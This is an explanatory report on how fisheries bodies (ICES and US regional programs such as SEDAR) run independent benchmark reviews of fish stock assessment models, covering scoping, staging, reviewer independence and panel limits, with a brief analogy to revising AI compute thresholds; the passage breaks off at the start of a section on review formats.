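# Independent benchmark review of fish stock assessment models

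## What a stock assessment model does and what its review decides

A stock assessment model is a statistical model that estimates how many fish are in a stock (a population of one species that managers treat as a unit) and how heavily people are fishing it. Governments and fisheries managers use the estimate to set a catch limit, the most that boats may take from the stock in a year. Because nobody can count the fish to check the estimate, fisheries bodies send the data and the model to a panel of experts every few years for a full review, called a benchmark. The review decides whether the model may be used as the basis for catch limits until the next benchmark.

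The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental science body, does this work for the Northeast Atlantic and the Baltic. It gives yearly advice on 200 to 250 fishing opportunities there (ICES 2025). In the United States, eight regional fishery management councils share the work with the federal fisheries service, NOAA Fisheries.

The procedure is also relevant to compute thresholds in AI governance, which are amounts of training computation above which a law regulates or forbids an AI model. As algorithms improve, the same computation yields a more capable model, so a threshold has to change to keep matching the same capability. How much it should change depends on algorithmic progress, which nobody can observe directly and which has to be estimated with a statistical model and patchy data. Revising thresholds this way requires deciding which statistical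 model is good enough to change a legal number, and fisheries bodies have been making decisions of that kind for decades.

### From the catch to the catch limit

Stock assessment models use data on catch, abundance and life history, according to *Assessment and Management Strategy Evaluation Needs*, an older planning document for US fisheries science. The catch data come from port samplers, observers on boats and fishers' own reports, and should include fish thrown back dead. Research vessels collect the abundance data by fishing with standard gear at hundreds of points across the stock's range. Specimens from the catch and the surveys show how fast the fish grow and at what age they mature.

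An assessment team then fits a model to all this. The model is a simulated fish population with births, growth, natural deaths and catches, and the team adjusts it to match the observations as closely as possible. Its main outputs are yearly estimates of spawning stock biomass, which is the total weight of the mature fish, and fishing mortality (F), which is the rate at which fish die from fishing. Natural mortality (M) is the rate at which they die from all other causes, such as predators and disease. F and M are continuous rates, so they don't translate directly into percentages. For example, an F of 0.32 acting alone would kill about 27 percent of the fish in a year.

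A biomass of three million tonnes could be healthy for one stock and disastrous for another, so scientists compare the estimates with reference points, which are fixed values of biomass or fishing mortality. ICES's *Reviewing stock assessment methods for Northeast Atlantic mackerel* (2019) explains two of them. FMSY is the fishing mortality that gives the largest catch the stock can sustain, and MSY Btrigger is the lowest biomass at which boats should still fish at that rate. A third, Blim, is the biomass below which scientists expect reproduction to suffer. The assessment work also produces the reference points, and ICES considers those tied to maximum sustainable yield valid for five to ten years at most.

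Next comes a forecast, in which the scientists run the model a year or two ahead under different catches. Blue whiting, a small relative of cod that spawns west of the British Isles, shows how this looks in practice. The forecast that ICES published for 2026 includes these options:

| Catch in 2026 (tonnes) | Fishing mortality | Spawning stock biomass in 2027 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4,669,000 |
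| 851,344 | 0.32 | 3,838,995 |
| 3,447,737 | 2.8 | 1,500,000 (equal to Blim) |

ICES advised a catch of no more than 851,344 tonnes. It based this figure on a long-term strategy that Norway, the European Union, the Faroe Islands, Iceland and the United Kingdom had agreed on for the stock. The strategy leads to a fishing mortality (F) of 0.32, and ICES calculated the corresponding catch.

Public authorities request advice from ICES, expert groups do the analysis, and scientists with no stake in the matter review it. According to ICES, an Advisory Committee that includes scientists appointed by each member government then agrees on the text. ICES (2025) credited hundreds of scientists, from samplers in ports to drafting groups, for their work on one batch of advice covering 48 stocks in June 2025.

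The advice is not binding. Governments set the actual catch limits, alone or in negotiation with one another, and often set them higher than advised. For blue whiting, ICES (2025) had advised a catch of at most 1,447,054 tonnes for 2025. The advised catch in the 2026 forecast is 41 percent below that figure and 51 percent below the 2025 catch, which implies a 2025 catch of roughly 1.7 million tonnes. Campaign groups including ClientEarth complain that the EU has kept setting limits above ICES advice despite its own legal deadlines for ending overfishing.

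US law ties catch limits more closely to scientific advice. NOAA Fisheries' *Setting an Annual Catch Limit* describes the sequence. A council first calculates an overfishing limit, the catch that corresponds to maximum sustainable yield. Its Scientific and Statistical Committee then recommends a lower figure, the "acceptable biological catch", to allow for scientific uncertainty. The council sets the annual catch limit, which may not exceed the committee's figure. Before approving the council's measures, the federal fisheries service must confirm that they rest on the best scientific information available, which is the legal standard for the science behind a US catch limit. Much of the US review process exists to show that an assessment meets this standard.

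### Why nobody can check the answer

In his training slides, *Stock Assessment 101*, Porch (2023) repeats the fisheries scientist John Shepherd's remark that fish are just like trees, except that you can't see them and they keep moving.

Surveys only partly solve this problem, because most of them give a relative index. If the research net brings up twice as many haddock as last year, the stock has probably doubled, but calculating its actual size requires knowing what share of the stock a tow catches, which is hard to estimate. Tagging studies and calibrated acoustic surveys can give absolute numbers for some stocks, but these are also estimates. ICES's *Workshop on the review and future of state space stock assessment models* describes the newer "state-space" models as having one part for unobserved quantities, such as the true abundance, and a separate part for the observed catches and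 surveys.

NOAA Fisheries' *Fish Stock Assessment 101* (2012) compares assessment models with weather models because scientists calibrate both with many kinds of observation. The most important difference here is that a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, while an assessment scientist has to run another year of catches and another survey through a model to learn anything about the stock.

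Natural mortality (M) is the clearest example of a number that the model needs but the data contain little information about. *The Population Model*, a chapter from a manual by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, explains that modelers separate fishing deaths from natural deaths because they observe the catch but never the other deaths. In the simplest models, the analyst just picks a value for M.

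A formula that the British fisheries scientist John Pope devised around 1970 shows what the choice does. It works backwards through the life of a cohort, the fish born in one year. Suppose N(t+1) fish are alive at the start of next year and boats catch C fish during this year. Then the number alive at the start of this year is approximately

N(t) = N(t+1)·exp(M) + C·exp(M/2)

The first term is the number of survivors plus the fish that would have died naturally alongside them over a full year. The second makes the same adjustment to the catch, but only for half a year, because the formula assumes boats took the whole catch on one day in the middle of the year. Fishing mortality is then the natural logarithm of N(t)/N(t+1), minus M.

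Take 100 survivors and a catch of 300, and let two analysts disagree only about M:

| M | 100·exp(M) | 300·exp(M/2) | N(t) | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 122.1 | 331.6 | about 454 | 1.31 |
| 0.4 | 149.2 | 366.4 | about 516 | 1.24 |

The second analyst estimates 14 percent more fish, and slightly lighter fishing, from the same data. Very little of this difference comes from the shortcut. The exact equation gives about 446 and 499, a gap of 12 percent. Pope (1971), in *An Investigation of the Accuracy of Virtual Population Analysis*, tried the shortcut and the exact equation on a cohort of Arctic cod, and the population estimates differed by about 2 percent.

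Both analysts also reproduce the catch of 300 perfectly, so the fit can't show who is right. This is a problem for the claim in NOAA Fisheries' explainer that a close fit to the data indicates a reliable model. In a real assessment, surveys and age data narrow the choice but seldom settle it.

The 14 percent effect comes from one step, and it compounds with each further step back through a cohort's life. Each fish caught at age six represents about three fish at age one if M is 0.2, and about nine if M is 0.4.

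Pope held M fixed and studied a different gap in the data, the fishing mortality in the last year. The analyst must supply this value to start the backward calculation, and Pope described the choice as usually arbitrary. The effect of an error in it shrinks as the calculation moves back in time. For a heavily fished cohort, he found that doubling the starting value changes the early estimates by at most 7 percent. But according to the FAO chapter, the forecast, and therefore the catch limit, starts from the most recent year, when there are no later catches to correct the error. Later models estimate the starting value from surveys, so the debate is now about how far to trust the surveys.

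The outcome of that argument can change a catch limit substantially. In 2018 the mackerel assessment put the stock below MSY Btrigger, and the advised catch for 2019 was 42 percent lower than the year before. The assessment scientists had noticed that one new year of data from electronically tagged fish had changed how much each data source influenced the result. A workshop in March 2019 reconfigured the model, and ICES said the new version would probably change its view of the stock's size, fishing mortality and status against its reference points, although the stock itself had not changed. A later review, the *Benchmark workshop on mackerel and Norwegian spring-spawning herring*, changed the treatment of the tag data again and also revised the natural mortality rates for mackerel.

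Assessments of other stocks get natural mortality (M) in other ways. For cod, haddock and whiting in the North Sea, a separate group that models several species together supplies values that vary over time, according to ICES's *Working Group on the Assessment of Demersal Stocks in the North Sea*. So competent people working in good faith can disagree about M, which data to include and how much weight to give each source. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Terms of Reference for the Groundfish Stock Assessment Review Process for 2027-2028* (2026), a draft rulebook for the US West Coast, provides for "contested assessments", in which competing teams bring different models of the same stock, but notes that these have been rare.

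### What a benchmark settles

A benchmark is a review of the whole assessment, including the data, the assumptions, the structure of the model and usually the reference points. SEDAR (2024), the review program for the southeastern United States, describes it as "everything 'on the table'". ICES records the method from a benchmark in a stock annex, which the assessment team follows until the next benchmark. An older ICES notice gave the interval between benchmarks as three to five years.

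An update assessment reruns the accepted model with newer data. The Pacific council's draft forbids substantial changes to the data sources, the software, the structure of the population model, the statistical method of fitting it or how its outputs become reference points. It permits corrections and clear improvements if the team documents them. It also advises against updating any assessment ten or more years old. Reviewers mainly decide whether the assessment really is an update and whether the council can base decisions on it. If either answer is no, they should recommend a benchmark for the next cycle.

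A benchmark takes much more effort than an update. In SEDAR (2015), a benchmark took about nine months and an update about three, though SEDAR has since replaced these fixed types with components that the parties choose for each stock. Many systems also have assessment levels between the two.

If the last benchmark set M at 0.2, every update uses 0.2, and the analyst above who prefers 0.4 has to wait until the next benchmark to argue for it. Under current ICES guidelines, changing the natural mortality assumption generally calls for a review by people from outside the expert group.

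Reviewers decide whether a method is fit for use. On the West Coast, a review panel works with the assessment team toward one "base model" and identifies any model runs with technical flaws so that managers don't rely on them. The panel may find the assessment inadequate and suggest remedies, but it may not produce an alternative assessment or impose one on the team. Its conclusions go to the council's Scientific and Statistical Committee. At ICES, the Advisory Committee approves the outcome.

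Review panels don't decide how much people should catch. The West Coast draft instructs them to be neutral about risk and to "avoid matters of policy". Accepting a model leaves that decision open. The blue whiting forecast, for example, uses the same accepted model for a catch of zero, a catch of 851,344 tonnes and a catch that would drive the stock down to Blim.

For 1999, NOAA Fisheries recommended a quota for summer flounder, an overfished stock on the US Atlantic coast, that had only an 18 percent chance of meeting the target for fishing mortality. The National Research Council's *Improving the Use of the "Best Scientific Information Available" Standard* (2004) reports that an environmental group sued and won, and that the court suggested the chance should be at least 50 percent. Scientists could calculate the 18 percent and a review could have tested their calculation, but whether 18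 percent was high enough was a question about the law and how much risk to accept.

In practice the line is less clear than the rulebooks suggest, because the choice of method can greatly change the advice. In June 2025, ICES raised its catch advice for pollack in the Celtic Seas and English Channel from zero to a positive amount, citing the new assessment method and reference points from a benchmark (ICES 2025).

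## How a review is started, scoped and staged

The scientists who carry out a benchmark also have other stocks to assess, so each benchmark takes time away from routine work. Fisheries bodies must therefore decide which stocks to benchmark, how much of each assessment to reopen and how long to spend on it. ICES planned its system in 2008 and still uses the same basic structure. The US regions have changed theirs repeatedly, most recently because they have fewer staff.

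### The ICES process

An ICES benchmark starts with a proposal from an expert group, the team of scientists who assess a particular set of stocks. The Benchmark Oversight Group considers the proposals and makes recommendations to the Advisory Committee, which decides which benchmarks go ahead. According to ICES, the factors include how well prepared the scientists are, how serious the perceived risks are and how long it has been since the last benchmark. These factors can conflict, for example when a stock is overdue for a benchmark and at risk of overfishing but the survey data that would improve its model are still a year away.

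The next question is how deep the review should go. The guidelines that ICES published in 2023 distinguish three levels:

- At the expert group level, the group makes small, mainly technical changes to the method itself.
- A "review" is for one or two larger issues, such as replacing an entire data series or changing the assumption about natural mortality. Scientists from outside the expert group check the work, and the process generally takes a year.
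- A full benchmark reopens the whole assessment, including the question of whether the chosen method is appropriate at all. It generally takes more than a year from proposal to approval.

The analyst who wants to raise natural mortality (M) from 0.2 to 0.4 can therefore avoid a full benchmark, but the change still takes about a year. The Advisory Committee also chose the middle level for Northern Shelf cod, and ICES scheduled the work for September 2025 to August 2026.

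A full benchmark usually has two workshops. ICES's *Report of the Benchmark Workshop Planning Group* (2008) already had separate guidelines for each. At the data workshop, participants decide which catches, surveys and biological data to use. The assessment team then builds and compares models with those data. At the assessment workshop, participants agree on a method and usually new reference points. Stakeholders may take part, and external experts review the work throughout.

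The calendar in ICES's *Benchmarks* gives an idea of the pace:

| Stocks | Data workshop | Assessment workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Herring and sprat (2 stocks) | 2–4 September 2025 | 1–5 December 2025 |
| Whiting, Norway pout and golden redfish (3) | 17–19 November 2025 | 23–27 February 2026 |
| Flounder, megrim and Norway lobster (6) | 8–12 December 2025 | 2–6 February 2026 |
| Baltic salmon (2) | 18–22 May 2026 | 30 November–4 December 2026 |
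| Blue whiting, pollack and sole (3) | 7–11 December 2026 | 22–26 February 2027 |

Most teams have two to three months between the workshops to build their models. The salmon team had six months and also held a scoping stage in November 2025, a year before the final workshop. The flounder, megrim and Norway lobster team had only eight weeks for six stocks, but it used the same fairly simple type of model, SPiCT, for all of them. SPiCT uses total catches and an index of abundance, and doesn't need data on the ages of the fish.

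ICES also benchmarks methods that don't estimate the size of a stock. For example, it put a method for evaluating the risk of bycatch (the accidental capture of other animals) through a data workshop in August 2025 and a benchmark workshop that December.

After the workshop, the Benchmark Oversight Group and the Advisory Committee examine the results, and the Advisory Committee decides whether to approve them. The approved method then goes into the stock annex. ICES considers it vital to finish a benchmark well before the expert group's meeting, because the expert group needs complete documentation and the other two bodies need time to check it. A late benchmark can therefore miss a year's advice. For blue whiting, a workshop in February 2027 leaves time to use a new method in the 2027 advice, which will cover catches in 2028.

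### SEDAR's three stages

SEDAR, the program for the southeastern United States, began in 2002 as a thorough and open way to assess a few controversial stocks. It now covers all the major stocks of three fishery management councils and federally managed sharks, according to SEDAR's *Research Track, Benchmark, and Operational Assessment Process Guidance Document* (2023).

A steering committee of council leaders, federal officials and other partners sets the schedule, mostly by consensus. Priorities can change quickly. In February 2026, the South Atlantic council's list for 2027 was red grouper, then vermilion snapper, then snowy grouper (SEDAR, 2026). By July, the list started with king mackerel, Spanish mackerel and gag, another grouper (SEDAR, 2026). Red grouper had dropped to fourth, and vermilion snapper and snowy grouper were no longer on the list.

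Once the committee has scheduled a stock, the council and the agency that will do the assessment, usually NOAA Fisheries' Southeast Fisheries Science Center (SEFSC), agree on which steps to include. They then write the terms of reference, the questions that the project must answer. These matter a great deal in smaller projects, where participants may discuss little else.

A full project has a data stage, an assessment stage and a review stage. The assessment of Caribbean spiny lobster went through them as follows, according to SEDAR (2025):

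- **Data:** webinars from June to October 2024, then a workshop in person on 13–15 November.
- **Assessment:** a series of webinars from January to April 2025.
- **Review:** a workshop planned for August 2025.

In the data stage, working groups examine the species' catches, surveys and biology, and a panel then agrees on what to recommend. In an invented example from Gulf Council training slides, one scientist wants to leave out a survey because its samples are small and its signal is noisy, while another wants to keep it because there are so few data on the stock. The panel recommends combining it with a similar survey.

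SEDAR panels decide by consensus, not by vote. SEDAR's *Standard Operating Policies and Procedures* (2025), a draft that the steering committee revised and approved in February 2026, defines consensus as a position that all participants can "live with", even if they would prefer another. If a panel can't agree on a value, it can recommend several. The panel's recommendations are advisory, so the agency doing the assessment decides what to put into the model.

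Panels must also ignore how their choices would affect catch limits. If participants keep bringing this up after a warning, the chair may ask them to leave. The rule makes sense because many participants know which way a given choice would push the limit. They can still think about it, but they have to argue from the data.

In the assessment stage, the analysts build the model. In the traditional format, a panel of scientists follows their work through six to eight months of public webinars. In the review stage, outside experts decide whether the data, methods and results are sound. They can ask for extra model runs and minor corrections. If the reviewers find problems that the analysts can't fix during a workshop, they must describe in writing what needs to change and suggest how to review the corrected version (SEDAR 2025).

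The spiny lobster assessment never got its outside review. SEDAR canceled the workshop because the contract for the external reviewers had not been approved, and the Caribbean council's own scientific committee took over the review.

Even after a successful review, the council's Scientific and Statistical Committee can request more model runs before it recommends whether to use the assessment for catch limits, and NOAA Fisheries still has to confirm that the assessment meets the legal standard.

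### Why the Southeast dropped its research track

SEDAR's early success brought more stocks into the process, and the number of finished assessments fell well short of demand. Analysts often had to redo data and models several times because participants kept making new requests in the name of thoroughness.

The steering committee responded with three types of assessment: benchmarks, updates, and "standard" assessments, which fell between the two and could change a few important things. This was supposed to save time, but the councils and other partners asked for more benchmarks and standard assessments than the committee had expected, and the system became overloaded. Each partner had good reason to want a thorough assessment for its own stocks, but they all relied on the same data providers and analysts.

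In 2014, SEFSC and others proposed splitting the work in two. In a "research track" assessment, scientists would build a model and have it reviewed without producing catch advice. In an "operational" assessment, they would then run the accepted model with the latest data to produce the advice. Model developers would no longer have to rush to meet a management deadline, and data providers would have less work because they would need to supply final figures only for the operational assessment.

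The first research track assessment began in 2019, and the first operational assessments followed in 2020. The research tracks were very broad and took much longer than planned, which delayed the advice. Removing the deadline may have contributed, because a deadline gives people a reason to leave things out. The 2023 guidance allows 16 to 20 months for a research track and about six more for the operational assessment that follows. A benchmark that does both jobs takes 12 to 18 months.

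The councils' scientific committees were also uncomfortable recommending catch limits based on the operational assessments. In 2023 the steering committee therefore brought back the benchmark as a third option, between the other two.

This arrangement didn't last long either. In March 2024, the committee recommended dropping the research track and the named types, according to SEDAR's program manager (Neer 2025, *Review of Proposed Modifications to the SEDAR Process*). It also recommended quicker methods for less important stocks. The South Atlantic council's SEDAR committee did not oppose the plan but wanted more detail on how the changes would produce more assessments (SAFMC 2024, *Summary Report SEDAR Committee*).

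A more controversial proposal followed in February 2025, under which SEFSC would build the models internally, without the series of public webinars. The data and review workshops would remain public. SEFSC's *A review of proposed changes to the SEDAR assessment process* (2025) argued that the webinars rarely produced technical insights or engaged stakeholders effectively, and that organizing them took time away from modeling. It also argued that "transparency is not the same as participation", meaning that the public can see how scientists reached a result without taking part in every step.

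This distinction is reasonable, but SEFSC was judging meetings where outsiders questioned its own work, and its presentation included no figures on how often those meetings had changed a model. SEDAR staff did report that stakeholders were finding it harder to attend workshops and webinars, and thought most would be happy to take a phone call about a specific question instead.

The steering committee wanted to replace some of the lost input with "technical teams", small groups of scientists and fishers whom the councils would appoint and the analysts could consult informally. A NOAA lawyer warned that federal rules on public meetings would apply if a council appointed such a team and convened it as a council body. So in February 2026 the committee dropped the idea and agreed that SEFSC could contact whomever it wanted, which left the councils with less control over who gives advice.

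Staff losses strengthened the case for faster assessments. At the same meeting, SEFSC told the committee that it had 163 people, compared with 252 in its 2025 staffing plan. It was short eight lead assessment scientists and ten port samplers, and its capacity to sample catches in port had halved.

### Choosing from the 2026 menu

SEDAR now builds each project from a menu of components. The version that SEDAR (2026) updated in May takes the form of a decision tree with six questions:

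1. Does anyone need to identify or reconsider the boundaries of the stock? If so, the project starts with a separate set of online meetings.
2. Which data need review? A small working group can handle specific topics, a series of webinars can cover a limited number of data sets, and a week-long workshop can examine everything.
3. Should there be public meetings while the analysts build the model? If not, the agency works internally.
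4. If there are public meetings, which parts of the model need discussion? Again, a working group can deal with specific topics, while a full panel considers the entire model.
5. Does the assessment need external review? If not, the council's scientific committee reviews it.
6. How much should the reviewers and analysts interact? In a desk review, the reviewers work alone from the written material. In a hybrid review, they also have one webinar with the analysts. A review workshop brings everyone together for a week.

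The third question was blunter in the January version, which offered a choice between "ample public input, time intensive" and "no public input, timely" (SEDAR, 2026).

The South Atlantic council's plans for 2027 show how much projects can now differ. Spanish mackerel will have working groups on natural mortality (M) and on catches in the north, and gag will have one on reproduction. Red grouper will have a review of its stock boundaries and a full data workshop, while king mackerel will be assessed outside SEDAR. An analyst who wants a different value of M would only need to persuade the council and SEFSC to put that topic in the terms of reference.

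With the menu, reviewers don't have to reopen parts of an assessment that nobody disputes. SEFSC has estimated that an assessment with an existing age-structured model and few changes takes six to nine months, and each extra component adds time. But someone has to decide at the start which parts are in dispute, which is hard to do before the analysts have seen the new data.

King mackerel in the Gulf is a good example. The terms of reference dated from October 2024, and by June 2026 the project had held one data webinar and two assessment webinars. SEFSC then wanted to add Mexican data on landings and fish lengths, and the Gulf council asked for a review workshop. SEDAR now expects the assessment to be finished around mid-2027. The menu is only partly responsible, because the project began with an unusual format that the steering committee had already blamed for several problems.

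In July 2026, SEFSC told the committee that there was still general confusion about assessments outside SEDAR. Several partners thought the process was sound but poorly communicated. They agreed that council staff should explain the process better to the public.

### The Northeast and the West Coast

The Northeast also separates research from routine advice, but allows more improvements in the routine assessments. The Northeast Region Coordinating Council (NRCC), which brings together the region's fishery managers and federal scientists, introduced the current system in 2020. Its *Description of New England and Mid-Atlantic Region Stock Assessment Process* (2022) calls the two parts the research track and the management track.

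Management track assessments follow a fixed cycle of one to six years, depending on the stock. To set the first schedule, a working group scored stocks in six categories, including the importance of the fishery, the condition of the stock and its role in the ecosystem. NRCC members then negotiated the final schedule, using the scores as a guide.

The assessment scientist begins planning at least six months ahead and proposes what to change. An Assessment Oversight Panel of four scientists then decides how much review the changes require:

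- **Level 1** is a simple update. It goes directly to the council's scientific committee.
- **Level 2** allows moderate changes, such as recalibrated catch estimates. Reviewers spend one to two hours on it.
- **Level 3** allows larger changes, including a different natural mortality rate. It usually gets between half a day and a full day.

The panel also has to consider the changes together, since several minor ones can add up to a major one. If a simple update would change a stock's official status, for example from healthy to overfished, it moves up to level 2 even if the method is the same. This rule is useful because it directs attention to results with large consequences, but it misses serious errors that leave a stock's status unchanged.

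The research track is for more fundamental work, such as new stock boundaries or an untested type of model. The NRCC schedules these projects five years ahead and usually forms the working groups two years ahead. The final review meeting takes one and a half to four days. The accepted model normally produces catch advice only later, when scientists run it with current data in a management track assessment.

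Much of this system is now on hold. Because of reduced capacity, the NRCC cut the number of management track assessments starting in 2025 and postponed most research track assessments, according to the Mid-Atlantic council's web page *Fishery Stock Assessments* (MAFMC). The NRCC Assessment Working Group's *Report for August 2025 NRCC Meeting* (2025) responded to a request for a simpler process. In January 2026, the NRCC extended a pause in the work of the Assessment Oversight Panel and the committee that plans the research track through the end of the year (NRCC, 2026). The pause means fewer meetings, but it also suspends the panel whose job was to notice when a supposedly routine assessment needed more review.

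The Pacific council on the West Coast uses a two-year cycle for groundfish, bottom-dwelling species such as rockfish and sablefish. It selects the stocks for full assessments, and a federal or state team prepares each one. The team then meets a stock assessment review (STAR) panel for about a week, and the panel can request further model runs before the two groups settle on the base model. Update assessments go to members of the council's Scientific and Statistical Committee instead of a STAR panel.

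The main processes compare as follows:

| Process | Trigger | Duration | Stages | Product | Final approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICES full benchmark | Proposal from an expert group | More than a year | Data workshop, assessment workshop | Method in the stock annex | Advisory Committee |
| SEDAR benchmark (2023 rules) | Request from a council or other partner | 12–18 months | Data, assessment, external review | Reviewed model and catch advice | NOAA Fisheries, after the council's scientific committee |
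| SEDAR project (2026 menu) | Request from a council or other partner | 6–9 months with few changes, longer with more components | Chosen for each stock | Assessment and catch advice | Same |
| Northeast research track | Five-year schedule | Several years | Planning, working group, external review | Model for later assessments | NOAA Fisheries, usually after a management track assessment |
| Northeast management track | Fixed cycle of 1–6 years | At least 6 months from planning | Plan, assessment, review at one of three levels | Stock status and catch advice | NOAA Fisheries, after the council's scientific committee |
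| West Coast full assessment | Council's selection of stocks | Within a two-year cycle | Model development, STAR panel | Base model | Same |

### Thoroughness, speed and the number of stocks

With a fixed number of analysts, a fisheries body can review a few stocks thoroughly or many stocks lightly. The ICES calendar lists full benchmarks for 11 to 13 stocks in each year from 2026 to 2028, while ICES advises on 200 to 250 fishing opportunities a year. At that rate, a full benchmark for every one of them would take about 20 years. Many don't need one, since some advice uses simple methods and the two lower levels of review can deal with smaller problems. Even so, ICES seems unable to benchmark most stocks every three to five years, the interval given in its older notice.

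Money alone wouldn't quickly fix the shortage of analysts. SEFSC expected to hire two lead assessment scientists in 2026, but didn't expect them to lead their own assessments until late 2027 or early 2028. Until then, work on one stock can delay the assessment of an unrelated one. In February 2026, for instance, the South Atlantic king mackerel assessment had to wait for the Gulf red snapper assessment because both needed the same analyst.

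One response is to review similar assessments together. ICES does this when it reviews six stocks with the same type of model, and the Northeast does it by putting several assessments before one panel. The reviewers learn the method once and can compare how it performs across stocks. However, they have less time for the peculiarities of each stock, and any flaw they miss in the shared method affects every assessment that uses it.

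Another approach is to reserve outside reviewers for high-priority assessments. SEDAR noted at a July 2026 meeting that NOAA Fisheries does this, and that its priorities include first assessments, new types of model, conflicting data and decisions with major consequences for management. The councils' own scientific committees review the rest, but their members are already in short supply. SEDAR's partners said at the same meeting that they were struggling to find volunteers for review panels, partly because many qualified people had already worked on the assessment under review.

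## Who reviews, and what makes them independent

Reviewers have to understand stock assessment models and have no stake in the one they are judging. Few people meet both conditions, because many of the experts work for the agencies that build and use the models. Fisheries bodies therefore have rules about who chooses the reviewers, what past work disqualifies them and what they may do once on a panel.

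### The Center for Independent Experts

NOAA Fisheries gets many of its outside reviewers through the Center for Independent Experts (CIE), a program it set up in 1998 and pays a contractor to run. The current contractor, NTVI Solutions, mostly does IT work for the US Treasury. According to Federal Compass' procurement database entry, *Center of Experts (CIE) Independent External Peer Reviews*, NTVI won the contract in September 2024 against one other bidder, and the agency can spend up to $6.7 million on reviews under it by September 2029.

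NOAA Fisheries describes the procedure in *CIE Peer Reviews*. Whoever needs a review sends the agency's Office of Science and Technology a list of questions and required expertise. The contractor then chooses the reviewers, often from outside the United States. Each reviewer writes a report, which the contractor's technical team checks. The office publishes the report after confirming that it answers every question. NOAA Fisheries says it has no role in selecting the reviewers or approving what they write.

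*Independent Peer Review of the Gulf Shrimp SEDAR 87 Stock Assessment* (Powers 2025), a report by one of the reviewers, reprints the contract for reviewing the assessment of three shrimp species in the Gulf of Mexico. The agency wanted three reviewers who knew at least two of the three modeling methods in the assessment. Each could spend no more than 14 days on the review, including a five-day meeting in Tampa in June 2025. The reading list had 46 documents, and the reviewers were to receive the assessment materials at least two weeks before the meeting.

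Each reviewer had to begin the report by accepting or rejecting the work. He also had to give his own view on every question, especially where the panel disagreed, and criticize the agency's review process. NOAA Fisheries could turn down a report only if it was late, in the wrong format or missing an answer. A reviewer would therefore be entitled to the same payment whether he accepted or rejected the assessment.

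Powers accepted the main conclusions for brown and white shrimp, but reported that the models for pink shrimp were too weak to support any advice. He also found a smaller problem in the brown shrimp assessment. The maximum sustainable yield should equal the biomass multiplied by the share of it that boats take. The analysts' harvest rate gave the right yield (0.531 × 405 = 215), but the fishing mortality they derived from it gave one that was too high (0.617 × 405 = 250). He recommended that they report only the harvest rate.

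The agency paid about $68,667 for a 2025 CIE review of the assessment of menhaden, a small oily fish on the Atlantic coast, according to GovContractFinder's *B-Task Order 7 CIE Review* (2025). Howell, who took part, lists two CIE reviewers and a separate chair. That is about $34,000 per CIE reviewer, presumably including travel and the contractor's overheads.

In *Comparison of Scientific Review Processes*, Michaels and Shivlani (2011) counted 528 reports that the program produced between 1999 and 2011, or about 41 a year. They considered the program's reviewers highly independent, but Michaels worked for NOAA Fisheries and Shivlani for the CIE.

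### The federal rules and the ICES approach

The rules behind these contracts are in the guidelines for *National Standard 2*, the part of US fisheries law that requires managers to use the best scientific information available. NOAA Fisheries added detailed standards for peer review to the guidelines in 2013. The guidelines do not have the force of law.

The guidelines bar reviewers who contributed to the work under review or who have a conflict of interest, meaning a financial or other interest that could significantly impair their objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. Examples include the investments, employers, grants and consulting contracts of the reviewer, or of people with whom the reviewer shares substantial financial interests. The proposed standards, as Michaels and Shivlani described them in 2011, also listed lobbying and advocacy. The final text omits both,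 but its list is explicitly incomplete.

In fields with few specialists, an agency may appoint someone with an unavoidable conflict of interest if it promptly discloses the conflict to the public. Reviewers should rotate so that the same person doesn't keep reviewing the same science, but the agency may reappoint someone if it can't find another expert.

The agency must write the questions before it selects the reviewers, and may not change them during the review. This makes it harder to choose questions that suit a particular panel, or to drop a question when the answer looks unwelcome. The questions must allow a broad evaluation of the work and may not include requests for policy advice. The public should get at least 14 days' notice of a panel meeting.

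ICES relies less on contracts. A benchmark workshop there usually has two chairs, one from within ICES and one external, and at least two invited external experts. "External" means outside the group that assesses the stock, so these reviewers may well work for a fisheries institute in another member country. They discuss the model with the assessment team as it changes during the workshop, and usually add their own comments to the final report. They can therefore influence the model early, but by the end they are judging choices they helped to make, which the US rules try to prevent.

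### What a panel may not do

SEDAR's review panels, much like those on the West Coast, are not allowed to give specific management advice or conduct an alternative assessment.

The first limit has a background in US law, which bars a council from setting catch limits above the recommendations of its scientific committee "or the peer review process". NMFS's *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; National Standard 2* (2013) argues that peer review exists to ensure the quality of the science, and that the committee gives the council its final scientific advice. It therefore rejects the reading that both bodies could recommend a figure, with the lower one applying.

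There are also practical reasons for the committee, not the reviewers, to recommend the catch. The reviewers leave after a week, while the committee has to defend its recommendation and revisit it the next year. A panel that could recommend a catch would also attract pressure from people who care about the number.

Whether a flaw in a model matters depends on how managers will use the model. Powers doubted that the shrimp model's long-term average yield was the maximum sustainable yield, which would be a serious problem for a manager who wanted to fish up to that level. But he thought it was safe to conclude that the stock was healthy, whatever the model, because surveys showed three to four times as much brown shrimp as before 1990 and catches had fallen by about half. Reviewers can give this kind of advice without recommending a catch, and it is probably more useful to a council than just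 being told that the model is accepted.

The ban on alternative assessments is harder to judge. If reviewers built their own model, nobody independent would be left to review it. They would also have only a few days to do work that takes an assessment team months, and would bypass the public meetings where scientists and fishers agreed on the data. The agency would have to maintain a model that its own analysts hadn't chosen.

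However, the ban also protects the analysts' basic choices. Often the best way to find out whether a result depends on a model's structure is to build a model with a different structure. Reviewers can ask for sensitivity runs, in which the analysts change an assumption and run the model again, but these runs usually don't change the structure. If the panel thinks the structure is wrong, it can only send the assessment back with written remedies, while managers still need a catch limit.

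The line between correcting an assessment and producing an alternative one isn't always clear. A panel that asks for a run with a natural mortality (M) of 0.4 instead of 0.2 is requesting an ordinary sensitivity run. If it then has M vary with age, reweights the surveys and replaces the analysts' preferred run with the result, it has arguably produced a new assessment. In older instructions, SEDAR acknowledged that the boundary was "a subjective decision" and left it to the panel's collective judgment. It also allowed the panel to modify the model's configuration and assumptions. The rules that SEDAR approved in February 2026 mention only sensitivity runs and minor corrections.

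Reviewers can still usefully check an assessment with some calculations of their own, without replacing it. Powers applied a conventional population model to the results for brown shrimp and found that two common beliefs about the stock, one about its maximum size and the other about how its growth slows as it gets larger, were probably incompatible. He suggested that the shrimp had become more productive over time.

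For controversial stocks, a better solution is to have a second team build the competing model before the review, as the West Coast rules for contested assessments allow. The panel can then compare two finished models without having a stake in either. The main drawback is that most regions can barely staff one team per stock.

### What reviewers can ask for

How far reviewers can probe a model also depends on the format of the review. SEDAR's *Review Components* (2026) compares the three that it offers:

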